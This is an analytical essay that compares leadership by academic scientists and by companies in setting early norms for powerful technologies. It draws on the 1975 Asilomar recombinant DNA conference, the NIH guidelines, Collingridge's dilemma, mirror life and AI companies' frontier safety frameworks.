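# Whether Publicly Funded Scientists or Corporate Researchers Should Set the Norms for Early-Stage Powerful Technologies

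## What happened at Asilomar and the lesson Paul Berg drew

Research on a new technology usually begins before any law covers it. Until one does, researchers rely on norms, which are shared rules of conduct that a law or a funder may or may not enforce. Scientists, officials and critics of science disagree about who should write those norms. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1980, argued in 2008 that publicly funded scientists, meaning researchers at universities and public institutes supported mainly by government grants, should work out the rules with the public. He said they should do this before company researchers, whose employers expect to profit from the technology, come to dominate the field.

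Berg drew this lesson from the early years of genetic engineering. He had postponed one of his own experiments because colleagues thought it dangerous. He later led the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, where biologists agreed safety rules for the whole field.

### Recombinant DNA and the experiment that Berg postponed

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy the result. In the method that spread in the 1970s, a researcher cuts two pieces of DNA with the same restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA only at particular points. The cuts can leave short, matching overhanging ends that stick together. One of the pieces is normally a vector, or carrier, which is either a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy). The researcher puts the joined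 DNA into a bacterium, most often the gut species *Escherichia coli*, which copies the foreign gene along with its own genes as it multiplies. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that biologists hoped to use such bacteria to make drugs such as insulin, and were terrified that they might create a disease by accident.

Berg wanted to carry genes into mammalian cells. He chose Simian Virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, as his vector. SV40 can insert its DNA into the chromosomes of cells it infects, so Berg reasoned that any foreign DNA joined to the virus would go in too. His group spliced in *E. coli* DNA containing three genes for digesting the sugar galactose, as Berg recalled in his 2008 *Nature* essay, *Asilomar 1975: DNA Modification Secured*.

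In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack worried that if bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus escaped from a laboratory, they might settle in people and give them cancer. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". The fullest account of the call and its consequences is in Fredrickson (1991), *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Fredrickson wrote partly as an insider, because he directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, when it issued its rules.

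Accounts differ on whether Berg planned to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says he did not. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for an institute that works on AI risk, treats it as the natural next step, and Fredrickson reports that Berg called this step off. Berg consulted other scientists, found that he could not rule out a danger to his staff, and told his co-workers in the autumn of 1971 that the step would have to wait.

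He also asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists attended the meeting, which was also held at Asilomar, in January 1973, with no press present. They went through the evidence on the known viruses and found no case of one causing cancer in humans. The published proceedings contain nothing about recombinant DNA.

### From the Gordon Conference to the moratorium

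Joining DNA was slow, specialised work in 1971. It became much easier the next year, when a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated the restriction enzyme EcoRI and Mertz discovered that its cuts left sticky ends. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford then used the enzyme to join two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and inserted the product into *E. coli*.

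Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal week-long gathering of specialists in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience exclaimed that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning those still present voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee. A smaller majority voted to publish the request as a letter in *Science*, which made public a matter biologists had until then handled among themselves. In the letter, Singer and Söll wrote that combining DNA might produce hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature."

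The Academy turned to Berg. By then the danger that Pollack had seen in one laboratory was spreading to others. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some scientists requesting plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. He met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974, and in July eleven scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, signed a public letter with four recommendations.

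The first was a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a stated class of experiments. It covered two types:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to form toxins, where they did not already have it;
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The signatories also urged colleagues to weigh any experiment that joined animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They had no power to enforce any of this. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that many scientists resented both the restrictions and the way the group had announced them, yet everyone observed the moratorium. The list of forbidden work was short, partly because its drafters wanted to improve the odds that others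 would accept it, according to Grace. Universal compliance with a narrow ban that lasted about seven months is evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but compliance with a broader or longer ban would be stronger evidence.

### The conference of February 1975

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February. Cobb and Fredrickson both put attendance at about 150, while Fredrickson's printed list of participants has just over 140 names, not counting the press. Berg himself decided whom to invite. Most of those invited worked at universities or public institutes, about 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they file nothing until the meeting ended.

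A few company scientists also took part, from General Electric, the drug companies Searle and Lepetit, and the research institutes of Merck and Roche. Aaron Shatkin of the Roche Institute chaired the working group on animal viruses. Berg later remembered that Eli Lilly, then the main producer of insulin, had sent someone, but the participant list includes nobody from Lilly.

David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the five organisers, opened the meeting by telling participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Three working groups then reported on plasmids and bacterial viruses, animal viruses, and the DNA of higher organisms. Scientists in each specialty feared that outsiders would restrict their work. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now demanded an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions the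 plasmid group wanted. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge, asked whether anyone present believed the work carried no hazard.

Brenner also did the most to promote biological containment, the idea that got the stalled argument moving again. Until then, the discussion had mainly concerned physical containment, such as cabinets, filters and sealed rooms. Biological containment meant weakening the bacteria and vectors so that they could not survive if they escaped. One group of virus specialists stayed up that night and had a design for a safer vector by morning.

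On the last evening, a panel of lawyers explained what the scientists might owe if their work hurt somebody, and the organisers spent the night writing a provisional statement. Berg called for a show of hands on it just before lunch the next day. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against it, among them Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The NIH advisory committee met for the first time the day after the vote and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

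### How the rules matched precautions to risk

The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rests on two principles. Researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. By containment, the organisers meant both physical barriers and weakened host organisms that keep an experiment's products from escaping or surviving outside the laboratory. They set out four levels of containment and a further class of experiments that nobody should yet do.

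| Level | Main precautions | Examples of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | As above, plus no pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work likely to create aerosols | DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates and simpler organisms, in the safest host available |
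| Moderate | As above, plus gloves for infectious material, negative air pressure, and weakened hosts and vectors | DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates; most work with DNA from animal viruses |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened hosts | New antibiotic resistance in the most virulent human pathogens |
| Deferred | None then available was good enough | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; toxin genes; cultures above 10 litres that make harmful products |

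Suppose a researcher in 1975 wanted to copy random fragments of mouse DNA in *E. coli*. The organisers thought DNA from warm-blooded animals such as mice was more likely than other DNA to contain viruses that could infect people, so she would need a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened strain of bacteria. Once she had fully characterised a fragment and found it harmless, she could copy it in an ordinary vector, and when safer vectors became available she could move to a low-risk laboratory. A researcher joining DNA from two bacteria that already exchange genes in nature would need little more than a clean bench and good laboratory habits, because the experiment would create nothing new.

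Berg and colleagues admitted that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", so they planned to start with strict safeguards and revise them as knowledge grew. They judged large-scale work riskier than small-scale work. Nobody had yet put the method to practical use in early 1975, but they warned that serious problems might come later, when industry, medicine and agriculture took it up.

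### The NIH guidelines of 1976

By Singer's account, the NIH advisory committee worked intensively for a year and a half to turn the statement into working rules. Fredrickson released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They divided experiments into three broad classes: "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers copied random fragments of an organism's DNA in *E. coli*; the insertion of genes from viruses, plasmids and other small sources into *E. coli*; and work that used animal viruses as vectors. Within each class, NIH assigned every type of experiment a physical and a biological containment level.

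The physical levels ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant standard microbiological practice, and P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding aerosols. P3 put the whole laboratory under negative air pressure, and P4 added the air locks, protective clothing and exit showers that laboratories use for the deadliest known pathogens. The biological levels ran from EK1 to EK3 and were named after K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. At EK1 researchers used ordinary K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required a strain altered so that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding the strain to animals to confirm that it was safe.

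NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding. It could withdraw support from a laboratory that broke the rules, and it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. The first version applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded. A company that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines.

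Public argument grew after the conference. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, remembered fears of new plagues and of changes to human evolution. Legislators at every level of American government proposed controls, but none of the proposals surveyed by the National Library of Medicine became law. NIH kept its rules largely intact until the end of 1978, then relaxed them in stages. By 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health from any of them. The episode is good evidence that a small profession can agree on rules quickly and keep them, but it doesn't show whether such rules would have held back a serious danger, because the danger turned out to be slight.

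### Berg's claim and its four parts

Berg ended his 2008 essay with advice for other fields. He wrote that scientists from publicly funded institutions should, as early as possible, "find common cause with the wider public" about the best way to regulate an emerging technology. Once company scientists begin to dominate the research, "it will simply be too late". Grace reprints the passage in a note, but in her main text she paraphrases it as advice to act before commercial interests become involved, which is an earlier deadline than Berg's. The Asilomar organisers had already missed that earlier deadline, since a company scientist chaired one of the working groups. It is fairer to test Berg's actual deadline, which they met because companies were still far from dominating the field.

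Berg's claim has four parts, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right. The first is that publicly funded scientists should lead. This is good advice only if their position makes them better judges of risk than company researchers, or at least gives the public more reason to believe them. Publicly funded scientists filled almost every seat at Asilomar in 1975, so the meeting offers no real comparison between the two groups.

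The second part of Berg's lesson is that scientists should work with the wider public, which goes further than what he did at Asilomar. Journalists came to observe and lawyers came to advise, but five scientists wrote the statement and other scientists voted on it. Anyone who cites the conference as a success for Berg's whole recommendation has to explain how a meeting of invited specialists counts as finding common cause with the public.

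Berg says scientists should help set rules as early as possible. The biologists did move quickly, with a moratorium thirteen months after Boyer's talk in New Hampshire and NIH guidelines three years after the talk. But acting so early meant that the first rules rested on guesses about hazards nobody had measured. Berg's advice therefore depends on whether rule-makers can loosen or tighten early rules as they learn, as NIH did, and on whether waiting would do more harm than guessing.

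The last part of Berg's lesson, his reason for acting quickly, is the boldest. He says that once companies dominate, regulation comes too late, not just that it becomes harder. He doesn't define dominance in the essay's closing lines or explain there why it would make regulation too late. There are at least two possible reasons. Company researchers might refuse to follow rules that other people wrote, or the prospect of profit might weaken the political will to write any. Berg believed that something like the second had happened in Congress once the first biotechnology companies appeared. The two explanations call for different evidence, since good compliance by companies would count against the first but not the second.

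### Why the question has returned with AI

Grace studied Asilomar to compare it with efforts to prepare for advanced AI. She found the two alike in several ways, including the novelty of the threats and the speculative reasoning about them. She also found that eminent molecular biologists had led the action on recombinant DNA, while AI researchers in 2015 rarely led the action on AI risk, a difference that bears on Berg's claim.

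Another difference, which matters more for Berg's deadline, is that the firms training the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier AI companies, now do much of the research that matters most for those models' safety. Several of them publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that tie stated model capabilities to stated safeguards. If Berg was right about company dominance, it may already be too late for publicly funded scientists to act on AI, but if he was wrong, rules made after companies enter the field could still work.

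There are three main positions on what to do about this. Supporters of Berg's view want publicly funded scientists to lead, early and together with the public. Others want company researchers to lead, arguing that they know the technology best and have the means to make it safe. A third group wants neither to decide alone, and objects that both proposals leave a large role for self-regulation, in which people make the rules that restrict their own work. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha take this third position in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology. They dispute Berg's account of Asilomar as a success and warn other scientists against using it as a model.

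## The case for publicly funded scientists leading early

The closing lines of Berg's 2008 essay state his conclusion without much of the reasoning behind it. A supporter can fill in the reasoning from Berg's other writings and from the events of the 1970s. At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

1. The people who do the experiments notice a hazard before anyone else does.
2. The public believes their warning, because it goes against their own interest.
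3. Academics can disclose things that firms keep secret.
4. A public funder can make a norm a condition of its grants, which holds researchers to it even if they never agreed with it.
5. Opposition and investment harden with time, so a norm that is easy to set early becomes difficult to set later.

The argument depends on its first four steps to show why publicly funded scientists should lead rather than company researchers or government officials, and on the last step to show why they should hurry.

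### Who notices the hazard and who believes the warning

Working scientists raised the early alarms about recombinant DNA, though, as Grace points out, nobody had given them that job. Outsiders could hardly have done it. Baltimore told Grace that he knew of nobody who had predicted the efficient new methods of joining DNA. Baltimore (2022), in *Session I Keynote*, also recalled that the National Academy of Sciences was slow to answer the letter from Singer and Söll, whereas Berg's small group drafted its request for a moratorium in a day.

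These scientists worked at universities and public institutes because that was where the technique was in use. Berg told Grace that for the first five or even ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood it, and that his own department sponsored a programme to teach industry scientists. So the people who noticed first here were publicly funded. In a field where firms do the leading experiments, as they do in much of AI, the same reasoning favours company researchers.

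Pollack worked among people who used the new methods, but he did not need them for his own research. He later said that if he had been using them, he would probably have found a reason not to worry. The person most likely to speak up may therefore be a knowledgeable colleague rather than the experimenter. Universities and research institutes have many such colleagues, because people there hear about each other's work.

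When Berg explained in 2004 why Asilomar had succeeded, he put trust first. The scientists most involved in the research had raised the risks themselves, even though they had every reason to want to be left alone. He thought this earned them credibility, and that people would have been suspicious of whatever the scientists proposed next if the warning had come from an investigative reporter or a disaffected colleague. He also credited the presence of journalists.

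The reasoning is plausible, because people discount reassurance from anyone who profits by giving it but have no such reason to discount bad news from the same person. But the evidence is thin. Berg was judging his own profession's reputation and cited no measure of public opinion. In a 2011 interview that Grace quotes, he recalled that after the NIH guidelines came out, some critics called them too weak, others said they did not trust the scientists, and Congress began to respond. The warning seems to have earned the biologists trust only for a while.

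### Openness in universities and secrecy in firms

Pollack could object to Berg's experiment in 1971 because Mertz had described it to people outside her laboratory. A company scientist would normally need an employer's consent to do the same, and a firm that hopes to patent or sell the result has a reason to refuse. Supporters of Berg's view can therefore expect hazards to become known sooner when universities do the early work.

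Academic openness had its limits even then. In 1973 Cohen and Boyer drafted a paper on frog DNA with a sentence advising readers to consider the potential biohazards of such experiments. A reviewer called the sentence "ridiculous", and they took it out, according to a history Grace quotes. Openness can also spread hazards. Andrew Lewis of NIH hesitated to send other laboratories a hybrid virus he thought might be dangerous. Watson confronted him and threatened, among other things, to tell Congress that Lewis was withholding publicly funded materials.

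Since then, universities have behaved more like firms. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a US law, encouraged researchers with federal grants to patent and license their discoveries. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), researchers then stopped discussing their work openly for fear that a competitor would get there first. If that is right, public funding alone does not keep science open, and rules should be made by the time commercial money enters a field, well before firms dominate it.

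Universities had begun to seek money from recombinant DNA before the 1975 conference. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that a few weeks beforehand Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out in time, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

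### The grant as a means of enforcement

Trust and openness can help scientists agree on a norm, but getting people to follow a norm they dislike is a different problem. A public funder, unlike a conference, can make compliance a condition of its grants, as NIH did with its guidelines. The funder can do this without a legislative vote and can revise the rules as evidence comes in.

The method suited recombinant DNA because NIH supplied more than 90% of the research money at the time, by the estimate Baltimore gave Grace. Two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow the same rules, so university biologists had few ways to get funding without accepting them. The National Library of Medicine adds that scientists were already used to guidance from NIH committees.

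Biologists all observed the 1974 moratorium before NIH attached any rules to its money, so professional pressure was enough to briefly halt a few kinds of experiment. Grant conditions mattered more later, when researchers who thought the guidelines excessive still had to follow them.

Berg's phrase about company scientists coming to "dominate" research is also clearer when read in terms of funding. A condition on public grants covers nearly all the work in a field if public agencies pay for 90% of it, but only a small part if they pay for 10%, however wise the condition is. On this reading, Berg's deadline passes gradually as private money overtakes public money, and it can pass even if company scientists don't object to rules. Firms may still choose to comply, as they largely did with the NIH guidelines, but the funder can't compel them to.

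### Berg's doubts about repeating Asilomar

In his 2004 article, Berg said the Asilomar model could not settle disputes over embryonic stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops as well as it had settled the one over recombinant DNA. In 1974 the public first learned of the danger from scientists who also offered a plan for dealing with it. Those scientists acted promptly and publicly, made some sacrifices, and finished before an "entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition" could form.

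Berg wrote that the newer disputes often involved economic self-interest and, increasingly, nearly irreconcilable ethical and religious conflicts. The biologists of 1975 disagreed about risk, but they all wanted the research to go forward and did not want others to write the rules. People who disagree about the moral status of an embryo share no such goal, so they have little incentive to compromise. Berg concluded that only politics, where a majority can decide, might settle such questions.

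Berg held this view alongside his 2008 claim, though a critic could take it as an admission that undoes the claim. The critic could argue that scientists who cannot broker an agreement where money and values are at stake should not lead on every new technology. But InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes a sentence from the 2008 essay itself in which Berg repeats that a conference on such contentious views would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation".

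Where the dispute is about money, Berg's doubt explains why he insisted on acting early. Economic interests grow as a technology develops, and a firm with a product and investors has more to lose from a rule than a firm with neither. If a conference is likely to fail once those interests are strong, scientists should hold it before then.

Disputes over values are different because they may exist from the start. Someone who believes it is wrong to destroy a human embryo will object to the first experiment as firmly as to the thousandth, so no conference can be early enough to precede the objection. Berg's doubt does weaken his claim about these disputes, unless finding "common cause with the wider public" means something much closer to ordinary politics than what happened in 1975.

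Grace reports that both Berg and Baltimore thought the 1975 conference succeeded in large part because its organisers kept it to scientific questions. Berg defended that choice in 2004, writing that gene therapy and genetically modified crops were still far off in 1975 and that the organisers accepted that people would deal with such issues as they became "imminent and estimable". Yet by 2004 genetically modified crops were on his own list of questions that a conference like Asilomar could not resolve. The organisers had good reason to postpone the subject, since they could barely assess the experiments in front of them, but by postponing it they missed the period in which Berg's advice would have applied.

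### The size of the field

Apart from any influence of companies, early action may also be easier because fewer scientists have to agree. The astronomer Martin Rees argued in 2003, in a passage that Grace quotes, that a voluntary agreement like the one at Asilomar in 1975 had become far harder to reach because the scientific community was far larger and competition, driven partly by commercial pressure, was more intense. Physics Today's *Martin Rees encouraging scientific responsibility* (2006) reports that he made the same argument in the *Guardian* that year, as president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and added that a consensus would have to be worldwide to be effective. He later told the Academy of Achievement that far more nations were now involved and that there had been no biotechnology industry at the time of Asilomar.

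In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan describes the same change in biology. He says "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work in 1975, so it was reasonable to put the experts in one room. The tools have since become cheaper, easier to use and widely available, and he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting happening again. He now also believes that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

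Rees mentions commercial pressure and the size of the community together, but they create different problems. As more universities take up a field, it can outgrow voluntary agreement even while public grants still pay for nearly all of it. Scientists can then no longer rely on everyone knowing everyone else, but a funder can still enforce its rules. When private money takes over, the funder loses that power too. Berg's deadline refers only to companies, so it probably comes too late for norms that depend on scientists knowing one another.

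### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem behind Berg's advice in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology fairly easily while it is new, but they do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

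*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives a reason for the second half of the dilemma. The benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and concrete and go to particular people or firms, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread thinly across everyone. By the time the harms are clear, the people who benefit have a stake in carrying on and resist control. Berg feared this hardening in biology, and Collingridge's account implies that it is likely in many other fields.

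Collingridge's dilemma supports Berg on timing, but it does not help show that publicly funded scientists should lead, because anyone who sets rules early has too little knowledge, whoever pays their salary. Collingridge was not arguing for leadership by scientists either. Genus and Stirling describe his aim as giving more influence over technology to people whom decision-makers usually leave out. His proposals for making technology easier to control included reducing the dogmatism of experts.

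The first half of the dilemma also gives Berg's supporters reason for caution. The scientists at Asilomar overestimated the hazards, and they relied heavily on weakened bacteria that, Grace reports, were hardier than people then believed. Baltimore told her that the participants spent little time on dangers more than about five years away.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer choices that people can correct. He advised keeping several technical options open, so that society does not depend on any one of them, and making decisions that do limited harm if they prove wrong. An early rule that is hard to lift would fail that standard, but the NIH guidelines meet it because they included a procedure for amending them.

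There is also evidence against his strongest claim, that once companies dominate it will "simply be too late". *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lags behind a technology but often catches up. Advocates of regulation tend to lose at first but do better later, when the harm has grown and engineers have shown that the remedy is affordable. The article cites estimates that air pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people a year in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls. Regulators achieved this reduction even though the coal power industry was deeply entrenched.

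A great many people died before those controls arrived, so late regulation is a poor substitute for early regulation even where it works. Regulation can catch up only if the harm can still be stopped when it arrives. The article counts these cases as successes on the condition that nature does not suffer sudden collapse or irreversible damage. A power station stops polluting when its owner closes it, but an escaped organism that can reproduce may be impossible to recall. The claim that regulation will come too late is most believable for technologies whose first serious accident could be irreversible.

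The same article lists risks from scientific research among those that societies have managed best, in contrast to risks from technology already in use. This supports Berg's preference for acting at the research stage, but it doesn't show whether scientists or officials deserve the credit.

### The warning about mirror life

Mirror life is the closest recent test of Berg's advice, because scientists warned about mirror organisms while they were still hypothetical. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth generally uses only one. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Individual mirror molecules could be useful, and Cobb mentions new ways to fight infection as an example. But a complete mirror microbe could be extremely dangerous, because it might evade normal immune responses and interact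 unpredictably with other life.

In December 2024, dozens of leading researchers published a warning about mirror life. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, belonged to the group that called for a moratorium. She has said that biologists in 1975 were combining the properties of existing organisms, whereas making mirror life would mean building from scratch something that does not exist in nature.

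Two months later Adamala joined about 300 people at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. One of the meeting's five themes was synthetic cells and mirror life. According to Cobb, who took part, participants discussed whether to ban such research or allow it responsibly, who should decide which synthetic cells people may create, and how anyone could enforce the decision. Berg's claim raises much the same questions, and the people best informed about the subject had not settled them.

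One argument for allowing some of the work rests on the ignorance that Collingridge described, since nobody can measure the danger of an organism that nobody has made. A loosely defined ban might also stop useful research on mirror molecules. A supporter of the moratorium can reply that allowing dangerous work is the worse mistake, because scientists can lift an unnecessary halt within months but may never be able to recall a mirror bacterium. This is a strong argument against making whole organisms but a weaker one against work on single molecules, which cannot reproduce.

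The anniversary meeting also gives some support to Rees. In 1975 the participants voted on one statement, and only a handful opposed it. In 2025 the organisers soon saw that they could not get a common position even within each theme. They instead published every statement that at least a tenth of the participants, about 30 people, endorsed. There were 27 of these "entreaties". Those on mirror life were among the more detailed, and Cobb thinks they were implicitly addressed to leading scientists, funding agencies and governments. Some of the difference arose because the organisers had invited a far more varied group to discuss many more subjects. Still, a request endorsed by 30 people carries less weight than a vote of nearly the whole field.

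Like Berg, Cobb concludes that a technology should be debated before it becomes a commercial reality, and he offers mirror life as a case where scientists have learned this lesson. The mirror-life researchers followed Berg's advice on timing, and acted earlier than he did. But researchers who stop this early also give up little. Adamala described the subjects of the 2025 meeting as "technologies that barely exist right now", whereas many biologists in 1974 had experiments ready to run and stopped anyway. Compliance with a moratorium on mirror life will be more informative once someone is close to making a mirror cell and has a reason to finish it.

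Funders could strengthen the norm before then by refusing to fund work aimed at mirror organisms, much as NIH made compliance with its guidelines a condition of its grants. That would bind only the laboratories they support. A private company, or a laboratory in a country whose funders had not joined in, could continue the work, and a single organism escaping from either could still spread.

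## The case for company researchers leading

A norm attached to public grants cannot bind a company that pays for its own research. People who want company researchers to lead start from that limit and argue that whoever builds a powerful technology sees its newest forms first, controls whether anyone else gets them, and stands to lose a great deal if they do harm. In AI, much of this argument comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued it in detail while also asking governments for binding rules.

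### Knowledge inside the company

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. It found that the models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the systems behind the speed-up were unreleased, and three of them had finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

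Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that outside observers and policy makers struggle to tell how fast the research is moving because most of it happens inside the companies. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reprints his statement. A university scientist who based a norm on published results would be relying on outdated measurements.

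But METR's researchers were outsiders too. They learned what was happening once Anthropic gave them internal data and let them interview its staff. The argument from knowledge therefore supports giving outsiders access at least as well as it supports letting employees set the rules.

Companies can also run tests that outsiders would struggle to match. Anthropic aimed to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing the system with reward programmes it had run on its biological-weapons safeguards since April.

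Even researchers with full access to a model cannot answer every question about its risks. In the post introducing the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those tests cannot show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Company researchers still face the ignorance that Collingridge described, but they have better data than anyone else.

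### Control over release and the speed of revision

A chief executive can order a pause in research, whereas the biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 could only ask their colleagues to stop. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. He had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that staff would have to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. None of these measures needed a legislature's vote, which also means that no one outside the company could have insisted on them.

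Companies can also rewrite their rules quickly. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves far faster than political institutions. In four years, he writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. NIH, by comparison, took more than a year to turn the Asilomar statement into guidelines. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. It issued the second, 37 days after the first, partly because readers had found a definition unclear.

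Being able to change a rule quickly matters most when the rule is based on guesses, as early rules usually are. This speed helps the public only if the company uses it to correct mistakes. A company that can tighten a rule in five weeks can loosen it just as quickly, and it does not have to consult anyone first unless a law or its own governance requires it to.

### Liability and reputation

The argument from self-interest is that the profit motive, which Berg saw as the obstacle to regulation, gives companies a reason to be careful. If a company causes an accident, injured people can sue it, customers can leave, and investors can sell their shares. Academic scientists also fear lawsuits, as the lawyers at Asilomar made clear, but their laboratories have no share price to protect.

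Anthropic's recent history offers some support. The company went public in November 2026, and WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not punish him for it, although one day's trading can have many causes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also credits the company with costly safety decisions, such as holding back its Mythos model and filtering biological questions very aggressively.

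Legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), however, say that the demands of being publicly traded could cloud decisions that might lower the share price, including whether to delay a risky model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this provision to neutralise the trust in a dispute over safety.

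Liability works best for harms that a court can trace and a company can afford. It gives a company good reason to prevent a fault that injures a thousand customers, but much weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company pays the same whether it owes twice its assets or a hundred times its assets. Frontier safety frameworks are supposed to cover those catastrophic risks.

### How a frontier safety framework works

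Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's central idea, which the company calls an if-then commitment, is that if a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company must have specified protections in place. The original method has four steps.

1. The company chooses a capability that would make a model much more dangerous and defines a threshold for it.
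2. It tests its models and judges whether any of them has reached the threshold.
3. It specifies the safeguards that a model past the threshold needs.
4. It decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back, depending on whether those safeguards are ready.

The method's first serious use was against biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards called ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise build them. The company had planned several layers of protection: varying access by user, running classifiers (smaller models that check questions and answers as they pass), searching past conversations for misuse, and repairing any jailbreak it found. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also specified that the company could deploy a model if its abilities were well short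 of the threshold, or if they had passed it and the stronger safeguards were working.

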